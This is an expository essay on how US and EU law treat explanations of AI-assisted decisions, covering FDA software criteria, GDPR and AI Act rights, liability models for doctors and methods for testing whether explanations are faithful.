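In the United States, an explanation can change which rules apply to the product. Congress decided in 2016 that some clinical decision support software is not a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the American regulator of drugs and devices reissued on 29 January, interprets the four criteria that such software must meet:

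1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

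The head-scan software fails the first criterion because it analyses images. It remains a device however well it explains itself.

Other cases depend on the fourth criterion. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics of a patient with end-stage kidney disease and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. Suppose two companies sell such programs. The first program shows the doctor which guideline it applied, which of the patient's data it used and which values were missing, while the second shows only the list. Under the FDA's approach, only the first program can stay outside device regulation, even if both always produce the same list.

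To meet the criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and users, explain the inputs in plain language, and describe the method, the data behind it and the clinical studies that validated it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. The FDA adds that a doctor will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the program applied its logic to this patient. It warns against information overload and says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance is not binding, so developers may choose other approaches.

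The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It bases this reasoning on automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). The radiologist who cleared the patient's scan may have made an error of omission. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar data can fall outside active oversight, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

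The 2022 version of the guidance treated urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving it to the fourth leaves the overall approach unchanged, and that the FDA still has not clarified when a decision is time-critical. The move does make it clearer that an explanation does not count if nobody has time to read it.

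In the National Law Review, the law firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest above all in labelling and interfaces that support independent clinical judgement.

Leaving device regulation also changes what happens after an injury. A company that sells a device may need the FDA's authorisation before it can sell it, and must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The company with the well-explained kidney program has neither duty, so an injured patient may find no official file on its product. But the company also loses a possible defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, called premarket approval. (Devices that reach the market through the easier clearance route generally get no such protection,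 under *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996.)

The program is lawful without FDA review because the doctor is not meant to rely primarily on it. That gives the company another argument, besides the learned intermediary doctrine, for blaming her if she follows a bad recommendation. Congress did not write the criterion to allocate damages, and a court could find that no busy doctor would have checked the guideline. Still, the company can use the screen that exempts the program from review as evidence against her. She can respond with evidence of how people use the program in practice, which the FDA does not routinely require.

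### When a score counts as the decision

The rights of people affected by a decision depend on how much the human reviewer contributed to it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where such a decision is allowed, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If Article 22 is read literally, a bank could avoid both rules by having an employee sign each loan refusal.

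The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, closed part of that escape route in the *SCHUFA* case. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it disclosed her score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

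The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The effect was significant because the bank drew strongly on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

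The judges also worried that nobody would explain the score if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Under the ruling, SCHUFA owes OQ an explanation and may calculate such scores only under one of the GDPR's exceptions (necessity for a contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent).

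The CJEU did not say what share of refusals makes reliance "strong", and no percentage could show this on its own. Suppose a bank rejects 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The loan officers could reach that rate by judging each file before seeing the score, without relying on it, or by looking only at the score. To tell which happened, an investigator would have to compare the officers' decisions with and without the score, or check whether they noticed when the score was wrong.

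Because 68% of the hospital system's flags are false, a radiologist who confirmed all 140 could hardly claim to have used her own judgement. One who confirmed about 45 would have a much better claim, although the number alone does not show that she confirmed the right ones.

In *SCHUFA*, one company passed a score to another. If Herbert's employer had built its ranking system itself, the question would be whether Herbert's review was more than token. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement does not remove a decision from the scope of Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

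### What a meaningful explanation contains

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

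The Austrian court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. He listed the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, he also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

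The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation, in concise and intelligible form, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that right, because most people could not follow either. Complexity also does not excuse the agency from explaining. The explanation is meant to let her state her view and contest the decision, so she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

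The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have received the loan with €300 more in monthly income. She could then check whether the bank recorded her income correctly. But a loan officer could not use this explanation to judge whether the score was a good prediction. It also leaves out other changes that would have worked, such as paying off a credit card, and the bank chooses which one to mention.

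The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. Even a clear explanation based on equal weights fails this requirement if the agency used other weights. The CJEU said that if the agency's real profile of CK differed from the result it had given her, the agency must explain how it arrived at the real profile. The court did not say how to test whether an explanation is faithful when the model is too complicated to inspect directly.

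### Article 86 and the decisions the GDPR misses

If a reviewer considers the case properly, the decision is not solely automated, so the GDPR right to an explanation no longer applies. April could then learn less about her rejection because Herbert reviewed her case carefully. Article 86 of the AI Act fills this gap by covering decisions that a deployer takes *on the basis of* the output of a system listed in Annex III. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, these include decisions in which a person has the final say.

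April would have to show that the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on her, and that she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She could then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is broader than an explanation of the output, because Herbert's employer would also have to say what Herbert did with the ranking. It may also be shallower, since the system's "role" could mean only that it produced a ranking Herbert considered.

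The patient with the missed bleed probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86, which does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. It does cover the emergency healthcare triage systems listed in Annex III, and she could argue that software that flags urgent scans for a radiologist is one of them. Otherwise she depends on her medical records and on what a court orders the hospital or the company to disclose.

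It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Union's *Article 113*, which sets the AI Act's dates, fixes 2 August 2026 as the general date but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general date did not move. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the plain text it has applied since August. But Article 6, which determines when a system on the Annex III list is high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An employer could argue that no system will legally be high-risk before December 2027, so there is nothing to explain until then. April could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and that lawmakers could have postponed it if they had wanted to. Her reading fits the wording better, but an employer's lawyer could reasonably contest it.

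Even if she is right, she may not know that AI was involved, and so may not know to ask for an explanation. The Article 26 duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them has been postponed. For the next year or so, some rejected applicants may have a right to an explanation without having a right to be told that AI was involved.

### American notices and state rules

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required a lender that turns down an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or both made the decision.

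The official commentary on Regulation B deals with decisions that combine scoring and human judgment more directly than the European rules do. If the lender rejects an application at the scoring stage, the reasons must relate to the factors it scored. If the application passes that stage and an employee then rejects it, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. Either way, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, which is close to the CJEU's wording.

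The commentary also allows more than one method of picking the principal reasons from a score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. With invented points, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
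|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Time at address | 10 | 18 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| Repayment history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 21 | 6 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name income and time at address under the first method, and time at address and repayment history under the second. Both lists describe the same score and refusal. An applicant who is told about her repayment history may look for an error in her credit file, but if she is told about her income, she may look for a better-paid job instead. A neural network offers many more ways of choosing which reasons to give than this score, which anyone can add up on paper.

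California takes an approach similar to the GDPR's. Its privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 on automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then tell people about the technology before using it and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output. These duties do not apply if a human who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that wants to avoid explaining its system to April therefore has a reason to make sure Herbert understands it, or at least to claim in its records that he does.

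Colorado's 2024 AI act, in its original form, went further by also covering systems that were only a substantial factor in a decision. It required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, including how and how much the system had contributed. It also let people correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. The legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026 while the dispute over its content continued. The 2024 text is a useful model for notices about AI-supported decisions, but it is not a reliable guide to current Colorado law.

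### What regulators and courts can see

Regulators need much more material, with less simplification. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation of its design, its testing and the measures that help deployers interpret its output. Authorities can demand this documentation and, under strict conditions, the source code. The provider duties apply from the same postponed dates. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority. If April complained, the authority could inspect material that she would never see, but the complaint would not get her damages.

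When a company claims that an explanation would reveal its secrets, a court or data protection authority decides how much the person may see. Dun & Bradstreet made that claim, and an Austrian statute supported it by generally excluding access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a blanket rule. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the court or authority, which weighs the interests in the individual case.

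This arrangement helps with faithfulness as well as secrecy. CK could not have checked the claim about equal weighting, but a court with the real formula could, perhaps with an expert's help. The court then has to explain what it learned in a form she can use, though the formula itself may stay with the court.

### No law sets a passing score

Engineers have developed many metrics that score explanations for properties such as faithfulness and stability, but none of the laws discussed here sets a score that would prove compliance. The AI Act requires providers to state the accuracy of a high-risk system and the metrics they used, but it sets no minimum score for explanations. The GDPR calls for meaningful information, and the FDA calls for a basis that a professional can review. The commentary on Regulation B comes closest to a numerical standard, stating that more than four reasons are unlikely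 to help the applicant, but this concerns the number of reasons and not their quality.

Technical standards do not fill the gap. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) is a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes ways to make systems explainable to different groups. Providers can use them to decide what to disclose and how, but neither is designed as a pass-or-fail test of an explanation. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to accompany the AI Act.

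So no score on an explainability metric can currently prove that a provider or deployer has complied with any of these laws. Compliance depends on whether a particular audience can use an explanation, and a metric computed from the model alone contains no information about that audience. A radiologist may misread the coloured patch on a scan even if the patch scores 0.95 for faithfulness. If the metric is sound, the score could support the narrower claim that the patch marks what influenced the software's output.

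A future European standard could still set a threshold. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Meeting the threshold would then help the provider show a market regulator that its system complies. It would not establish that the hospital gave its radiologist enough time, or that she was right not to report a bleed on the patient's scan.

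## The argument that explanation moves liability to the human

A patient's lawyer can use an explanation against the radiologist, as in the case of the missed bleed, even though lawmakers who require companies to explain their systems generally expect the radiologist to benefit.

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, build a small mathematical model of this effect. They compare two extreme kinds of medical AI: an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without any explanation, and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its diagnosis as precisely as a doctor would. They conclude that a doctor who uses the Colleague bears nearly all the liability for wrong diagnoses, and they welcome this because it gives her a reason to think for herself. The paper contains few numbers, so the results below are calculated from its formulas with invented inputs.

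### Why it pays to agree with the Oracle

Suppose the Oracle is right with probability *p*. If the doctor rejects a correct diagnosis, the mistake is hers and she bears the full liability, *L*. If she accepts a wrong one, she can argue that the system misled her, or that its agreement with her shows she was not careless, and the company may then bear some or all of the liability. Wei and colleagues write her payoff in that case as *X*, which lies between −*L* (she bears all the liability) and 0 (the company does). If her final decision is correct, her payoff is 0.

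The expected loss is therefore (1 − *p*)|*X*| for agreeing with the Oracle and *pL* for disagreeing. With *p* = 0.9, *L* = 100 and *X* = −50, the expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for agreeing and 0.9 × 100 = 90 for disagreeing.

A doctor who cared only about liability would agree with the system whenever *p* was above |*X*| ÷ (|*X*| + *L*), which is one third with these figures. That doctor would go along with even a system that was wrong 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, the practice of treating patients in ways that protect the doctor from lawsuits, such as ordering needless tests. They accept that regulators would be unlikely to certify such a bad system, but the incentive to agree is even stronger with a good one.

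### What changes with the Colleague

With the Colleague, the doctor has seen the reasoning, so she alone is liable if she accepts a wrong diagnosis or rejects a right one. If she agrees automatically, her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L* = 10. This is twice her expected cost under the Oracle, where liability was shared, for the same behaviour with an equally accurate system.

Her alternative is to review each diagnosis. Wei and colleagues add two quantities for this, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *E* is the system's explainability, and *k* is the doctor's diligence compared with that of a perfectly diligent doctor. She detects an error with probability *kpE* and wrongly rejects a correct diagnosis with probability (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*). The expected cost of review is then:

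(1 − *kpE*)(1 − *p*)*L* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*)*pL*

The part before the plus sign covers the errors she misses, and the rest covers the correct diagnoses she rejects. For *k* = 0.9, the sum is (10 − 8.1*E*) + (9 − 8.1*E*) = 19 − 16.2*E*. Review beats automatic agreement (10) only if *E* is above about 0.56, and she is better off than under the Oracle (5) only if *E* is above about 0.86.

The same figures show what happens to patients and the company, assuming the company pays the other half when liability is shared and the doctor always picks her cheapest strategy.

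| System | Doctor's cheapest strategy | Wrong decisions per 100 | Doctor's cost | Company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Agree | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Colleague, *E* = 0.3 | Agree | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Colleague, *E* = 0.7 | Review | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Colleague, *E* = 0.9 | Review | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |

A poor explanation doesn't help patients and only moves the company's share of the cost to the doctor. A moderately good one helps patients, but the doctor still pays more than she did under the Oracle. Only a very good one helps both patients and the doctor, but the company gains from an explanation of any quality.

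Wei and colleagues point out that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to the manufacturer than accuracy, because it transfers control and then responsibility to the doctor. They also want certifiers to consider explainability alongside accuracy. That seems risky if a certifier accepts any explanation, since a company could escape most of its liability by adding a coloured patch as an explanation, even if it helps nobody.

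Under this argument, liability can still return to the manufacturer in one important case, when the explanation does not reflect how the system reached its diagnosis. An unfaithful explanation might make a wrong diagnosis look sound, or make a correct one look so odd that a competent doctor rejects it. The doctor would need some way to prove that the explanation was unfaithful.

The formulas also imply, though Wei and colleagues do not discuss it, that reviewing the Colleague's work becomes less worthwhile as the Colleague becomes more accurate. For a doctor with *k* = 0.9, review becomes worthwhile at *E* = 0.29 if the system is 70% accurate, but only at *E* = 0.93 if it is 99% accurate, because she has few errors left to find and many correct diagnoses that she might reject by mistake. So unless its explanations are close to perfect, a very accurate Colleague would lead her to agree automatically,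 which Wei and colleagues treat as a problem with the Oracle.

### How far to trust the numbers

The precise thresholds mean little, because no existing metric measures *E*. Wei and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which is what the software shows, from explainability, which a doctor achieves when she uses her medical knowledge to understand it, so *E* depends partly on the doctor. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explainable AI but concede that there is no obvious ground truth to test an explanation against. A hospital therefore cannot find out whether a product scores 0.5 or 0.9. Wei and colleagues also chose the formula *kpE* because it seemed reasonable, without fitting it to data on real doctors.

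Their formulas also leave out the doctor's own expertise. They say that a doctor facing the Oracle has only her personal assessment of the patient to go on, but the formulas let her only agree every time or disagree every time. Under the Colleague, her chance of detecting an error falls towards zero as *E* does, as if a radiologist could not read a scan without the software's help. Suppose she catches 60% of the Oracle's errors from the scan alone and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs. Her expected cost is then 0.04 × 50 + 0.018 × 100 = 3.8, compared with 5 for always agreeing. Reading the scan can therefore lower her expected cost without any explanation, and an explanation should be credited only for the errors she would otherwise have missed.

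People may pay less attention to a system that is usually right, so detection may not improve with accuracy as *kpE* implies. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. In the formula, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers the share of errors the reviewer catches if diligence drops from 0.9 to below 0.8.

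Another simplification makes the Colleague look worse for doctors than it probably is. In the formulas, the doctor bears *L* for every wrong decision, but in negligence she is liable only for careless ones. Wei and colleagues say that a court would ask whether another doctor could have spotted the error, but they don't include this in the cost of review. If courts excused half of a careful reviewer's mistakes and none of those made by someone who agreed automatically, review would cost 9.5 − 8.1*E*. This is less than the cost of automatic agreement at any level of *E*, and less than the cost of the Oracle when *E* is above about 0.56. This supports Wei and colleagues' conclusion, provided that the doctor can prove she was careful.

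The model also uses one accuracy figure and one penalty for every mistake. The hospital's bleed detector is 90% accurate overall, but only 45 of its 140 flags are right, so *p* is 0.32 for a flagged scan. If *X* is −50, the expected loss is 33.9 from agreeing with a flag and 32.1 from disagreeing. A radiologist who followed the formulas would therefore dismiss every flag, including the correct ones. The formulas give this absurd result because they treat dismissing a true flag as only twice as bad as accepting a false one. A missed bleed can leave a patient without the use of her arm, whereas a false flag often leads to nothing worse than another scan.

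The comparison with the Oracle depends heavily on *X*, which is a question about courts and not about software.

| Doctor's payoff when she accepts a wrong Oracle output (*X*) | Cost of agreeing with the Oracle | *E* above which the Colleague is better for her |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2 | None (review costs 2.8 even at *E* = 1) |
| −50 | 5 | 0.86 |
| −100 | 10 | 0.56 |

Either end of this range is plausible. Wei and colleagues cite a European Commission study that found only 547 litigated product liability cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016. Patients who find a defect too hard to prove may sue the doctor instead, which would push *X* towards −100. The presumptions in the new Product Liability Directive should make companies easier to sue. In England, the view that a professional needs to understand her tools counts against a doctor who relied on an Oracle, but she would owe nothing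 if a court found her reliance reasonable. Wei and colleagues offer no evidence about how judges or jurors would treat her.

These objections leave a more modest claim than the model's. An explanation can raise the standard of care by removing the excuse that the doctor could not have known. Whether that is fair depends on how much she could actually learn from the explanation.

### Whether to require explanations at all

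Wei and colleagues argue from the incentives that liability gives doctors. Philosophers and medical researchers disagree more broadly about whether anyone should use an opaque system for serious decisions. Those who would allow it mostly argue from outcomes. As Buijsman recounts, Alex John London argued in 2019 that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones harms patients, because some diseases go undiagnosed and some patients have unnecessary tests. If an explainable system finds 85 of 100 bleeds and an opaque one finds 90, the explainable system is the worse choice unless its explanations help the radiologist find at least five more. London also observed that doctors often cannot explain why successful treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

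Explainability does not always reduce accuracy. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two. Cinà and colleagues mention a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to follow as an ordinary clinical score. There is less reason to expect the same of models that read head scans, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

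Other opponents of requiring explanations have tried to show that reliability can serve the same purposes. Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman discusses alongside London, say that doctors are justified in trusting a reliable system, but their standard for reliability requires more than a high test score. A system that judged criminality from photographs of faces would fail it even if it scored well, because experts know that faces are not evidence of criminality. Krishnan (2020) argues that explanations are not needed to find discrimination either, since a company can look at how outcomes differ between groups. Herbert's employer could discover this way that its system ranked Black applicants below equally qualified white ones. That would protect later applicants, but Herbert still would not know whether the system was wrong about April.

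In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object mainly to using today's explainability methods for decisions about individual patients, and prefer rigorous validation. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection, users often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi does think explanations should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks.

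Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a similar complaint from Babic and colleagues, who warn that explanations computed after the fact give users a false impression of understanding the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding". It is a serious problem for the liability argument, because a court might conclude that the doctor could have caught the error when the explanation had only made her feel that she could.

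Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. If software highlights part of a scan, the doctor may recognise a kidney, but she cannot know whether the software responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Health records are different, because a blood glucose value has a clear meaning. If the software gives glucose as the main reason for a warning, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible for this patient. The reply seems right, but it does not help radiologists, who work with the highlighted images that Ghassemi and colleagues distrust as explanations.

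They also argue that a hospital need not choose between validation and explanation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients whom doctors later treat. An explanation can reveal that a model is implausible before anyone runs a trial. For example, one neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at low risk of death because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care. A developer who notices this can correct it before a doctor uses the system to decide whether to send someone home. But this is a reason to explain the model to its developers, which Ghassemi would accept, and it does little to establish who should answer for a particular decision.

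### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what count. He compares this view to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But he objects that an AI system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from an 86% accurate system, because they usually kept their own answer when its advice differed.

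Buijsman admits that in most experiments explanations have made little or no difference to people's decisions. He argues that the participants did not understand the systems any better afterwards, since they could not predict what the software would do with new cases. In his view, the experiments tested bad explanations, so we can learn little from them about the effect of real understanding. He may be right, but a hospital can only buy the explanations that exist. His reply also makes his claim hard to test, because whenever an explanation fails to improve decisions, he can say that it did not produce understanding.

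Buijsman is more persuasive about what happens after a mistake. Someone may accept every fact in her file and still think the decision was badly reasoned, but she cannot challenge the reasoning if nobody can state it. Developers also need to know why a system failed to be able to correct it. Sometimes the pattern of errors is enough. When a Tesla slowed down for a full moon, it was easy to guess that the software had mistaken the moon for an amber traffic light. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, though Buijsman concedes that even with a good diagnosis, engineers may not know how to repair a neural network.

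He adds arguments that do not depend on outcomes. Vredenburgh, for instance, holds that people need explanations to speak up for their interests and seek a remedy for unfair treatment. On this view, the employer would owe April an explanation even if its ranking system had never made a mistake. These arguments seem strong, but they concern what an institution owes the people it makes decisions about. They do not show that the reviewer could have prevented an error.

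Buijsman ends up recommending a change in the role of AI, and does not insist on explaining every system. If an opaque system produces better results in practice, he accepts that there is no outcome-based objection to using it. But he doubts that this will happen often when the reviewer's job is to accept or reject the system's answer. He prefers designs in which a person can justify the final decision without referring to the AI:

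- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and the doctor decides on the basis of test results that she understands.
- An insurer's software pays the claims it scores highly, and an employee examines all the others without AI assistance.
- A radiologist and an AI system screen mammograms independently, and a flag from either leads to further examination.

Such designs avoid the choice between the Oracle and the Colleague. If the sepsis doctor makes a mistake, a court can ask whether she interpreted the tests competently, as it would have before the software existed. But the software may never suggest the test that would have revealed the infection, and the doctor may not think of that test herself if she has come to rely on the software's list. It would then be just as hard to say who was responsible for the omission.

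### Sharing the decision

Whereas Wei and colleagues expect explanations to concentrate liability, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) expect them to spread accountability. Their framework, in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, separates accountability for products (the data, the model and the treatment plan), for processes (how people build and use those products), and for decisions about patients. Each organisation answers for its own products and processes. Clinicians and AI developers should answer jointly for the decisions, because the software influences the clinician, who may not understand its output and has to spend time and effort assessing it.

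In this scheme, the two groups communicate through explanations. A radiologist might report that the coloured patches keep appearing on the edge of the skull, and the developers could then investigate. Bagave and colleagues say that explainability does not completely solve the problem of accountability, and acknowledge that their framework has no empirical grounding yet.

Part of the disagreement with Wei and colleagues is only apparent, because a developer can owe the hospital an account of why its system failed without owing the patient damages. But part of it is real. Bagave and colleagues support joint accountability partly because opaque software deprives the clinician of knowledge, and this reason weakens as explanations improve. With a perfect explanation, they would have to rely on their other reason, that the developer still influenced the decision. A human colleague who gives careless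 advice also remains answerable for it, even if he explained it clearly. The name "AI Colleague" therefore fits Bagave and colleagues' view better than a rule that puts all the liability on the doctor who took the advice.

### The trade-off between explainability and responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues, whose three types of human involvement appeared earlier, claim that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. Wei and colleagues, whose argument sounds like the reverse, mean something different by an explainable system. The example of a route planner makes this difference easier to see.

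The simplest planner offers one route, which the driver can accept or refuse. Another offers several routes, and the driver picks one. A third asks questions, such as whom she is visiting and what she has to bring, and each answer affects what it asks next. It might finally suggest that she take the train. Each question gives her some information about what the software is doing. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as replacing one large black box with a chain of smaller ones that have human-readable steps between them, which makes the process more explainable.

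The same chain makes it harder to say who caused the result. Imagine a bleed detector that works by dialogue. It prompts the radiologist to say whether a bright spot is calcium, and she says yes. It then prompts her for the patient's age and medication, and reports no bleed. A log would contain all of this, but her answer about the calcium changed the later questions, and the wording of the software's question may have influenced her answer. If the spot was a bleed, it is hard to tell whether she, the software or the combination caused the miss. With a simple alert, by contrast, the software gives one output and she makes one decision about it.

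A log might help more than Chiodo and colleagues suggest. An expert could change the radiologist's answer about the calcium and rerun the case, as with a stored scan. That would work well if the software reported a bleed straight away. If new questions came up instead, someone would have to invent answers that the radiologist never gave. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, so trying them all would give the expert little hope of learning what the radiologist would have done.

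The trade-off therefore applies to explainability that comes from interaction. Wei and colleagues keep the interaction the same, with one diagnosis and one decision by the doctor, and vary how well she understands the diagnosis. Giving her better reasons for a single alert does not make it harder to separate her contribution from the software's. Both papers can be right, and engineers can avoid the trade-off to the extent that they can explain an output without involving the doctor in producing it.

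They do conflict if someone builds the AI Colleague to behave like a real colleague. Doctors question each other and change their minds when they hear a good answer. If the radiologist can only ask why the system gave its output, she still makes one decision at the end. But if the system revises its diagnosis in response to what she tells it, she has helped produce the advice she is supposed to check. Wei and colleagues assume that the causes of an injury will be "clearly distinguishable and observable" with an explainable system, but in such a conversation they may not be.

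The papers also differ on what should follow when responsibility is easy to attribute. Wei and colleagues argue that a doctor who understood the output should normally be liable for a wrong decision. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making her a scapegoat even then, because she may have been tired, badly trained or short of time for reasons outside her control. Their main example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking down at the time, but the car's software had repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver bore both criminal and civil liability. Her failure was easy to identify, but an explanation of the software's error would not have helped her in the time she had.

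## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Under Wei and colleagues' argument, a doctor can blame the manufacturer for an unfaithful explanation, but the doctor then needs a way to test its faithfulness. Many tests exist. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations, according to *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar. Which test makes sense depends on how the software produced the explanation.

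### How software produces explanations

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula, called a local surrogate, to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

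SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a bank's model scores the risk that an applicant will not repay. (The figures are invented.)

| What the model receives | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Repayment history only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Income adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.40. Repayment history adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.80.

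A model trained on income and repayment history cannot run on income alone, so the software has to fill in a repayment history. It can draw one from all other applicants or only from those with a similar income. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, these choices produce the same attribution values only if the features are independent, and income and repayment history rarely are.

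Image heat maps apply the same idea to pixels. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image. Other methods cover parts of the image and measure how far the score falls.

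A counterfactual explanation comes from searching for a similar case with a different result, such as the loan applicant with €300 more income. A model simple enough to read, such as a points table, needs none of these methods, though someone still has to choose which reasons to report. Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, is model output, not a calculation from the model's internal workings.

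### The main metrics

In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the model's score for a case *x*, and *φ*(*x*) is the explanation, written as a list of numbers. *R* is the part of the input that the explanation highlights.

| Metric | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate error | Sum of *π*(*x′*) × [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² over altered copies *x′* | Low |
| Comprehensiveness | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *R* masked) | High |
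| Sufficiency | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone) | Near 0 |
| Deletion | Area under the score curve as the top-ranked inputs are removed first | Low |
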